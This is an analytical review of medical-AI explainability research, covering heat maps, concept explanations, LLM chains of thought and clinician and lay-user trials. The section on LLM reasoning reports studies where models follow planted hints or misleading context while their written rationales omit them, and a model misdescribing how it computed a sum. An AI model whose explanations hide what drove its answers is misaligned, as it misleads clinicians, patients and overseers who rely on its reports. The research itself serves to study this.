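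Whether the ten similar cases faithfully explain the recommendation depends on how the system reached it. If the system took a vote among the ten, the cases are the basis of the recommendation, and the doctor learns something about where it came from. If a separate classifier gave the answer and the software fetched the cases afterwards, they show only what the network treats as similar. Neither design shows the doctor in what respect the images are similar, which may be an irregular border on the moles or a ruler in the photographs. Wienholt and colleagues describe a finer-grained variant, which learns typical image patches for each diagnosis and compares regions of the new image with them. The doctor can then see which region matched which patch, but still has to guess what made them match.

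Concept-based explanations are meant to describe the basis for a recommendation in medical terms. One approach builds the concepts into the model, which first scores features of a skin lesion, such as "irregular border" or "several colours", and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores. A doctor who thinks the border is regular can correct that score and see whether the diagnosis changes. Another approach tests a model that has already been trained. Researchers collect images with and without an irregular border, find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, and measure whether a small step in that direction raises the melanoma score.

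Of all these techniques, concept-based explanations come closest to identifying what a model found in a region of an image. But they can reveal only concepts that someone has defined. If nobody defined "ruler in the photograph" as a concept, the explanation for a model that relies on rulers will describe borders and colours instead. Concept names can also be misleading, because a score labelled "irregular border" may also reflect other information that happened to predict melanoma in the training images.

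### What an LLM writes about its own reasoning

An LLM generates its rationale in the same way as its answer, one piece of text after another. Many models first write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought). Each new piece depends on the text before it, so these steps can influence the answer, but the model may also have reached the answer another way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model's internal activity combined a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the digits and carried the one.

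Barez and colleagues consider a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, faithful only if the answer depends on its steps and no important cause is missing. They also list sound reasoning, but concede that it isn't strictly required, since a model may really have reasoned badly. Medical researchers often assume that a chain of thought is faithful. Of 35 medical papers in Barez and colleagues' survey, 14 relied on it as a true account of how the model reached its answer. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 analysis of the model DeepSeek R1, says that the model's written reasoning offers "a degree of interpretability that is crucial for medical applications".

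The usual test is to plant a hint that changes the model's answer and see whether its explanation mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known early version, a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the position and justified whichever option the model had picked. In a 2025 Anthropic study, which Barez and colleagues also summarise, the prompt contained a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

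Afolabi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical exam questions. The position trick no longer worked, as the models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases. When a plain hint named a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74–85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it just as readily.

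An AI explanation that fails to mention misleading text in its input matters more when the reader hasn't seen the source of that text than when the reader typed "the correct answer is B" themselves. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, give the example of a diagnostic error that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it reads like confirmed history. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave fabricated evidence for a wrong option or just asserted that the option was correct. They then checked whether the visible answers to a subset of 1,153 questions mentioned the sentence.

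| Model | Chose the wrong option: fabricated evidence | Chose the wrong option: bare assertion | Answer omitted the evidence | Answer omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| OSS-120B (large, open) | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the fabricated evidence, and the answers mentioned it less. For GPT-5.4, 61% of the answers that did not mention the assertion had adopted it. Roughly half of all its answers in the subset therefore gave the planted option with no sign of where it came from. The assertion shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 71 points when the sentence cited an authority, but by only 4 when it attributed the assertion to the patient.

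The two open models also show their full reasoning. It is usually longer than the answer and left out the planted sentence in only 2–19% of cases. The companies behind the leading closed models withhold this text, so clinicians who use those models have to rely on the less informative answer.

### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that hint tests prove less than people claim. A few sentences about a vast calculation have to leave things out, so a rationale that doesn't mention the hint may only be incomplete. They applied other tests to rationales that did not mention a hint, such as replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of these rationales passed one of the tests. Sampling many rationales for the same question also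 made it more likely that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, that chance was close to 90% for one model with 16 rationales. Sampling made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata.

Linzmayer and Elhadad's data partly support this view. They took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each chain off at various points, added the part before the cut to the same question with the planted sentence removed, and let the model finish. When the planted sentence was fabricated evidence, the model typically had at least a 50% chance of giving the wrong answer once it was given about the first third of the chain. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer, even though it omitted the sentence that had prompted it.

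For a clinician, though, an incomplete explanation can be just as harmful. She reads one rationale, not 16, and if an old note influenced the answer, she needs to know about that note most of all.

Other medical evidence suggests that the written reasoning often contributes very little to the answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered clinical details in exam questions, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever". In 72.9% of these edits, across 11 open models, the reasoning didn't reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. One model, asked about chronic mountain sickness, still reasoned about the acute kind. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, but a careful reasoner would have mentioned the change. Deleting or altering reasoning steps also had almost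 no effect on accuracy in most of the 14 models tested, and the nine standard open models did about as well with no written reasoning.

Most of these models were small, and exam questions may test recall more than reasoning. Barez and colleagues expect the written steps to matter more on harder problems, where a model can't reach the answer without them. The 72.9% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for the newest systems on difficult cases.

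### Can an unfaithful rationale still justify the advice?

Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer. They stress that this is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, which also requires the reasoning to misdescribe what drove the answer. They also stress that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer. Similarly, a cardiologist may recommend an anticoagulant out of habit and look up the guideline only when she writes to the patient's family doctor. Her letter doesn't describe how she decided, but its reasons can still be good.

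The same defence works for a chatbot. Suppose it writes that the patient is 72 and has high blood pressure, that each earns one point, and that the European guideline advises an anticoagulant at 2 points. Her doctor can check her age and blood pressure against her record, and the scoring and threshold against the guideline. If all of this is correct, the guideline supports the drug and the rationale is a good justification, even though it doesn't explain how the LLM reached its recommendation. This is probably the best use for an LLM's rationale, provided the reader treats it as an argument to check and not as a report of how the model decided.

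The defence is weaker when the problem lies in what the rationale leaves out. Every claim about the woman's stroke risk could be true while the text ignores a recent stomach bleed, and a doctor who checks the claims one by one will find nothing wrong. The hint experiments make this a realistic worry, because the models could argue for an option they had picked up from a planted sentence. If a system can write a fluent case for either side, its case for one side is weak evidence. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* warns that an LLM may reach even a correct diagnosis without considering the full range of alternatives. Readers have to consider what else could be true, even if the rationale doesn't prompt them to.

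A patient can't check some claims herself, such as a statement that her mole has an irregular border. No one can independently check a claim like "the benefits outweigh the risks for her", because it includes a judgement about how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, and no guideline can confirm that judgement for a particular patient.

A sound justification for one patient's diagnosis is little evidence that the model will be right about the next patient. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it from textbook knowledge. The explanation helps the doctor verify that diagnosis, but it could hide a systematic error, because copying will fail on patients who resemble past cases but have a different condition. A hospital deciding whether to keep the software needs to know about the copying, and so does anyone investigating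 an injury. If an error in an old note influenced the answer, a medically plausible explanation could lead investigators to look in the wrong place.

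## Do explanations make clinicians' decisions more accurate?

Researchers have to test explanations on the people who use them, because how accurately an explanation describes the model doesn't show whether it will help a doctor decide. The clearest experiments compare clinicians working alone, clinicians who see the AI's answer, and clinicians who see the answer with an explanation. Only the difference between the last two groups shows what the explanation adds. A headline figure that compares explained advice with no AI also includes the benefit of the advice itself.

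### Heat maps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's estimates. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps to explain those estimates. For three of the six cases, the estimates came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the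 example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised this to 75.9%, or to 77.4% with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points to 61.7%, and adding heat maps raised it only to 63.9%. This difference (2.3 points before rounding) was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The heat maps may therefore have lowered accuracy slightly or recovered almost two-thirds of the loss, but they almost certainly didn't recover all of it.

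These heat maps showed the model's bias about as clearly as a heat map can. The biased model had learned to predict age, so the colours fell on the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. To benefit, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what had influenced the model, notice that they were in the wrong place, and discard the estimate. Many participants may not have known to look. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics. Training beforehand might have made the heat maps more useful, but most real biases would be harder to see on a map than this one.

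### Small gains from explaining images

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that detects features dermatologists already use. It classifies a mole as a melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, then names those features and outlines them on the image. A heat map, by contrast, leaves the doctor to work out what the coloured region means. The classifier's output is a concept-based explanation, as described in the previous section, and it stays close to the rule the software applies.

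The researchers tested it on 116 clinicians, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis alone, then with the diagnosis and its explanation. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a clinician gets right, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% and then to 73.2%. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, although explanations significantly increased the clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. With explanations, the clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but that increase could easily be chance.

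A follow-up with an improved classifier had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with an explanation added, a significant gain of 2.8 points. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. They saw the same images both times, always with the explanation second, so some of the gain may have come from looking at each mole twice.

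Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants' average error was 23.5 days working alone, 15.7 days with an AI model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation, which showed regions of training images that resembled regions of the new one. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. With explanations, six participants' errors fell by up to 7.1 days and four participants' errors rose by up to 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including participants' age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

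The participants' comments were just as mixed. One felt that the explanations had improved their understanding, while another said they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". A third, much like London, wanted no explanation beyond proof that the algorithm was accurate. That view has some merit here, because the model's average error was only 9.4 days. But the task was unusual, since sonographers normally work out fetal age by measuring the head and are not trained to judge it by eye.

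| Participants | Alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, normal model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| The same clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| 116 clinicians, melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain MRI | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 clinicians, fetal age (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

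The neurosurgeons saw heat maps as explanations, and their figures come from a systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The average improved with explanations in all six rows, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but accuracy rose by at most 2.8 points in the five rows that report it. Practice could also explain the improvement in the last four rows, because participants always saw the explanations last. The hospital clinicians are the exception, because they were randomly assigned to see heat maps or not.

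### Step-by-step reasoning from an LLM

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a much larger gain from text. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case had a few lines of text and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis without any options to choose from. Chance assigned 24 of them to work alone. The others saw output from an early-2024 version of GPT-4, in one of three formats:

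- a short answer with one diagnosis (24 radiologists);
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with brief reasons (30 radiologists);
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23 radiologists).

The short answer raised clinicians' accuracy by 5.0 points compared with working alone, and the list raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. Step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 points, which is 7.2 more than the short answer, though the interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

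Asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 75% of cases with the short answer, 65% with the list (counting only its first choice) and 80% with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning therefore had correct advice on 16 of the 20 cases, and those who saw the short answer had it on 15. Each case was 5% of the test. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so one extra correct answer could raise their average by as much as 4.5 points if they would otherwise have missed that case. This is well over half of the 7.2 points.

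Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways of adjusting for this and for other differences between the groups.

| Analysis | Step-by-step reasoning compared with the short answer |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.2 points higher, significant |
| Adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other traits | 7.0 points higher, not significant |
| Adjusted for time taken and for the length of the advice and the answers | About 2.5 points higher |
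| Adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct | Significantly better, with the odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.7 times as high |
| Only cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format | 94.0% against 89.6%, not significant |

None of these analyses is conclusive. Adjusting for length may remove part of the real effect, since fuller explanations are bound to be longer. The last analysis addresses the confound most directly, but it has fewer cases, and Spitzer and colleagues point out that it excludes those where the AI's advice made the most difference. In the remaining cases, the list did best, at 95.8%. Step-by-step reasoning probably helped somewhat, but 7.2 points likely overestimates what the explanation itself contributed.

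The short answer averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step version, and the published example also gives reasons. It mentions a mass in the patient's eye and others in her liver, and concludes that she has metastatic cancer that probably began in the eye. So the experiment mostly compared a short explanation with a long one.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped because radiologists could use it to find the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25.0% to 30.6% with the short answer, practically the same rate. With the list, they accepted a wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. But the evidence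 on errors is limited, because 23 radiologists and four wrong answers give only 92 assessments. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups, so no format made human and AI together more accurate than either alone.

### When the AI is wrong

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that examined right and wrong advice separately. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years each worked through 15 cases, choosing a drug from five options. For each case, students spread 100 points over the options by how likely each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation, and spread the points again. The AI was right in 73.4% of cases, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions beforehand. The study measured accuracy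 as the share of points placed on the right drug.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Since the AI was usually right, explanations still helped on average, by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9).

The harm fell mainly on students who had started with the right answer. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, they ended with 35.7% of their points on the right drug without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations of correct advice helped students who had started with the wrong answer by about as much, raising their share from 74.6% to 88.4%. The first section's invented clinic showed the same pattern, where explanations made doctors better at accepting good advice and worse at resisting bad advice.

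Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the students must have thought the AI was. A student who has no idea which drug is right, and so puts 20 points on each, should put about 73 on the AI's choice after seeing its advice, because the AI is right about 73% of the time. If she puts 88 there, she is treating it as 88% accurate. By this measure, students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Students without explanations also overrated it, at 83.9% and 75.8%. Explanations therefore made students overrate the AI more, but they were not the main cause of the overrating when the advice was right.

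Some students saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues expected this to make explanations less harmful, but it made them more harmful. When the AI was wrong, an explanation reduced accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without them. The probabilities still helped somewhat, perhaps because the second choice was sometimes correct. Among students who saw an explanation when the AI was wrong, those shown probabilities put 11.6% of their points on the right drug, compared with 7.3% for those shown a single choice. Khanna and colleagues describe the probabilities as a failed safeguard, which is only half right, because explanations undid only part of their benefit.

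The figures differ between versions of this work, and the 2025 version is the better one to rely on. Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, apparently an earlier draft, reports a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right, a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong and an average gain of 3.2. Those numbers are inconsistent, since an AI that is right 73.4% of the time would produce an average gain of only 1.9 points. The 2025 version's numbers are consistent, and it includes the averages behind them. Both versions report that the most harmed group lost 14.4 points, but that group is students who were unsure at first in the draft and students who were right at first in the 2025 version.

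Written explanations also led to overreliance in a chest X-ray experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (2024). In it, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 images with an AI's advice, some with a written explanation, some with a visual one, some with both and some with neither. Participants did worse when the advice was correct but its explanation was full of errors, and correct explanations misled them into agreeing with wrong advice. A correct explanation can easily accompany wrong advice, because an X-ray may show the cloudy patch that the text describes even though the patient doesn't have the disease that the AI names.

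Spitzer and colleagues' figures show the first of these effects in two of their three explanation formats. Errors in the explanation cut the share of correct diagnoses that radiologists followed from 90.1% to 81.2% with the short answer, and from 87.7% to 75.0% with the list. With step-by-step reasoning, the share did not fall. It was 94.0% when the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% when it didn't. Either the radiologists forgave the errors because they already agreed with the diagnosis, or they didn't read the longer text closely enough to notice them.

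The kind of visual explanation also affects accuracy. In 2022, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw a box around the region behind the AI's diagnosis (a "local" explanation), and others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease (a "global" explanation). When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Boxes also led physicians to agree with the AI's advice faster, right or wrong, although they didn't rate the advice as significantly more useful. Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

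### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict partly because they use different comparisons. Spitzer and colleagues found a gain of 12.2 points over no AI and 7.2 over a short answer, and only the second figure is comparable with the 0.9 points in the first melanoma study. The studies also measure accuracy differently. A student in Khanna and colleagues' experiment could become more accurate by moving a few points without changing her choice of drug, while a radiologist in Spitzer and colleagues' study had to type a different diagnosis.

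The effect of explanations also depends on how often clinicians are right to begin with. Among students in Khanna and colleagues' study who started with the right answer, explanations raised accuracy by 0.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.4 when the AI was wrong. The published averages imply that the AI was right in about 84% of these cases, so explanations lowered these students' accuracy by nearly 2 points overall (0.84 × 0.6 − 0.16 × 14.4 = −1.8). The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points for students who started with the wrong answer. Explanations will therefore tend to show a benefit in trials of clinicians who are often wrong, but may show no benefit or even harm in trials of experts on familiar cases.

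This is consistent with an X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, cited by Nicolson and colleagues, in which explanations could help physicians who were not radiologists but did not significantly help radiologists. But expertise also makes explanations easier to check, so experts can sometimes benefit more. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely did such examinations were the most accurate group when shown only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the explanation. This may be because outlined features mean little to people who have seldom looked for them.

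The AI's accuracy matters because explanations mostly seem to make people follow its advice more. If the effects in Khanna and colleagues' table held for other AIs, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). Nearly all medical AI should be above that threshold on average, and newer LLMs are further above it than GPT-4o. An AI may still fall below it for a particular group, such as people over 80 if a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in them, and a persuasive explanation would then make their care worse.

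Khanna and colleagues propose withholding explanations when the AI's confidence is low or the clinician is skilled. The first rule works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. The biased pneumonia model would fail this test if its confidence for patients over 80 was as high as the example suggests. Clinicians would also soon learn that a missing explanation means low confidence, which might be useful to know, but it would be simpler to tell them directly.

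Many of the studies are also too small to be conclusive. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, had 28 participants who worked in breast cancer care, and the fetal age study had ten. A nonsignificant result in a group that small doesn't show that explanations have no effect. In the review that describes the neurosurgeons, only eight studies (15.7%) were rated at low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians' opinions of heat maps, and another tested people who were not medical experts. A pooled average would not mean much because the designs differ so widely.

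### From test cases to real care

All of these experiments used past or written cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. This could bias the results in either direction. A doctor on a ward can question the patient again or order another test, and may catch an error that would have fooled her in an online survey. But she also has less time, and in an editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' trial, which AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera and co-authors warn that time pressure is likely to make automation bias worse. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, by contrast, could take as long as they liked, and Khanna and colleagues paid their students for accurate answers. Nicolson and colleagues note that they captured only immediate reactions. A sonographer who used such a tool for years might learn to read its explanations or stop looking at them.

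The researchers also chose how often the AI would be wrong. The simulated AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, and half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' trial used a biased model. Errors could be much rarer in a hospital, and doctors who seldom see one may stop expecting them. Accuracy also doesn't measure benefit to patients. The melanoma studies gave equal weight to accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, although missing a melanoma can kill a patient and removing a harmless mole usually leaves only a scar.

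A trial in real care would need to give every clinician the same AI and randomly choose which of them see its explanations. It would also need to be large, because explanations are most likely to do harm when the AI is wrong, and a good system is rarely wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong for one patient in ten, and explanations raise the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow from 30% to 40%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need about 360 errors in each group, or roughly 7,000 patients in total, and more if each clinician treated many of them.

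## Do explanations help patients and the public judge AI advice?

Nearly everyone in the last section's experiments had some medical training they could use to check an explanation. Most patients have none, but many still consult AI. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll in which one in three people used AI for advice on their physical or mental health.

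Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same four kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who studied decorative reasoning. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The main figures DHInsights reports from the journal version match the preprint's.

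The lay people had a short lesson on the signs of melanoma. Each then looked at 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles, and decided which was which. An image classifier gave its own diagnosis for every photograph. The researchers picked the images so that it was right on exactly ten of the 12 (83.3%), close to its real accuracy. Chance decided which of four formats a participant saw:

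- a bare prediction, with the classifier's confidence;
- a Grad-CAM heat map;
- three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction;
- a few plain-language reasons written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images.

The classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the classifier's label and asked for the reasons behind it, with no option to reject the label. GPT-4V's text therefore justified the label whether it was right or wrong.

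### More help and more harm

With AI, the lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each format.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mainly made people follow the AI.

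The LLM explanation still has the best average because the AI was usually right. Suppose 100 people judge 12 images each, and the AI is right in 1,000 of these 1,200 decisions. Compared with no AI, a bare prediction adds 86 correct decisions when the AI is right and loses 29 when it is wrong, for a net gain of 57. The LLM explanation adds 134 and loses 42, for a net gain of 92. That is 35 more correct decisions than with the bare prediction, even though 13 more are lost to wrong advice.

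Average accuracy can't distinguish this from better judgement. A participant who copied the AI on every image would have scored 83.3%, compared with the 75.8% that people actually reached, but would have repeated every one of the AI's errors. Measures that sound stricter can have the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several types of data, reports that explanations increased "appropriate reliance" by 2 to 4 points. All of the gain came from people following correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

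### How accurate does the AI have to be?

A less accurate AI would shift the balance. Compared with a bare prediction, the LLM explanation gains 4.8 points when the AI is right (13.4 − 8.6) and loses 6.5 when it is wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If p is the AI's accuracy, the two formats are level when

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p)

which gives p = 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. Above that, the LLM explanation has the better average.

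The 58% figure only compares one format with the other, so it is not a safe minimum. By the same figures, AI advice is better than none only if the AI is right more than 61% of the time when it gives an LLM explanation (21.1 ÷ 34.5), or more than 63% when it gives a bare prediction (14.6 ÷ 23.2).

| AI accuracy | Change with bare prediction | Change with LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +6.3 | +10.0 |
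| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

At 60%, the explanation's only advantage is that it does slightly less harm. A patient also has little way of knowing whether the AI does that badly on moles like hers.

All of this assumes that the effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, which they may not. For example, people who keep noticing obvious mistakes by an AI will probably stop following its advice.

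The 58% is a rough figure because its inputs are also uncertain. After adjustment for age, sex and other traits, neither the LLM explanations' extra benefit when the AI was right (p = 0.18) nor their extra harm when it was wrong (p = 0.11) was statistically significant. Their better average result over the bare prediction wasn't significant either (p = 0.10). But the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice was significantly wider with LLM explanations, by 11.3 points (interval 1.0 to 21.6). The evidence that the explanations increased deference is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increased accuracy.

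With the AI, people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which was not significant. For real patients, this would mean fewer needless appointments but hardly any fewer missed melanomas.

### Why poor explanations persuade

In one case, the classifier called an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma. GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which was a fair description, but harmless moles can also be asymmetrical. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often it cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see, and a lay reader does not know how irregular a border must be to suggest melanoma.

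In MIT's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe says that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint supports part of this. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and informativeness, and the researchers classed it as low quality if it averaged below 3 out of 5 on either. When the AI was right, low-quality LLM text raised accuracy by about 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar images and about 11 points more than low-quality heat maps, which suggests that poor text persuades people more than poor images do. Among high-quality explanations, the three formats did not differ significantly.

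The claim that vague text persuades people more than good text has weaker support. The preprint's statistical model implies that low-quality LLM text raised accuracy about 10 points more than high-quality text when the AI was right, and made almost no difference when it was wrong. The model terms behind the 10-point difference are not statistically significant. The pattern could also have arisen without vague text being more persuasive, because the AI helped most with harmless moles, and a plain, harmless mole gives an LLM little to describe.

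### Are physicians really more resistant?

The physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses, with no options beyond an auto-complete list of 445 diseases. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. AI raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone gave the largest gain (25.8 points) and the LLM explanation the smallest (17.7). The difference was not significant, and its interval ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with the LLM explanation. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to bad advice.

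Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that the difference comes from how each group uses an explanation. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, so she catches a bad explanation. A lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. According to the preprint, text is also easier to accept than a picture. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar images themselves, while a paragraph gives them an interpretation. Someone who reads "irregular border" may then start to see one.

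This is plausible, and it fits Khanna and colleagues' medical students, whom explanations also led towards wrong answers. But the experiment can't establish it, because the two groups had such different tasks. If the lay people started at about 70% on the images the AI got wrong, their 21-point drop means they lost roughly 30% of their correct answers. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so losing the same share would have lowered their accuracy by only 3.5 points. About 38 physicians saw LLM explanations, with perhaps 95 wrong recommendations between them, so they would have had about 11 correct answers to lose. Three or so answers would therefore determine whether the physicians looked resilient or as suggestible as the lay people.

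Scores on the open-ended task can also miss deference, because a physician can switch from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a rash is Lyme disease, the physician thinks it is psoriasis, and the AI says atopic dermatitis. If she switches to the AI's answer, she has deferred completely, but her score is unchanged. In a choice between two labels, anyone who switches from the right answer to the AI's wrong one loses a mark.

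To deal with the difference in tasks, the researchers gave the physicians' images to 320 medical students and found a larger share of "deferential" participants among them. This comparison is better, but the measure is flawed because it counts participants as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Someone who ignored the AI and entered her own wrong diagnosis for the other images would get the same label. A physician with 11.5% accuracy, working alone, would get any two given images wrong about 78% of the time (0.885²). The students may therefore have deferred more or known less dermatology. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%), since weaker participants are more likely to get both of the images the AI got wrong wrong themselves, even without its influence.

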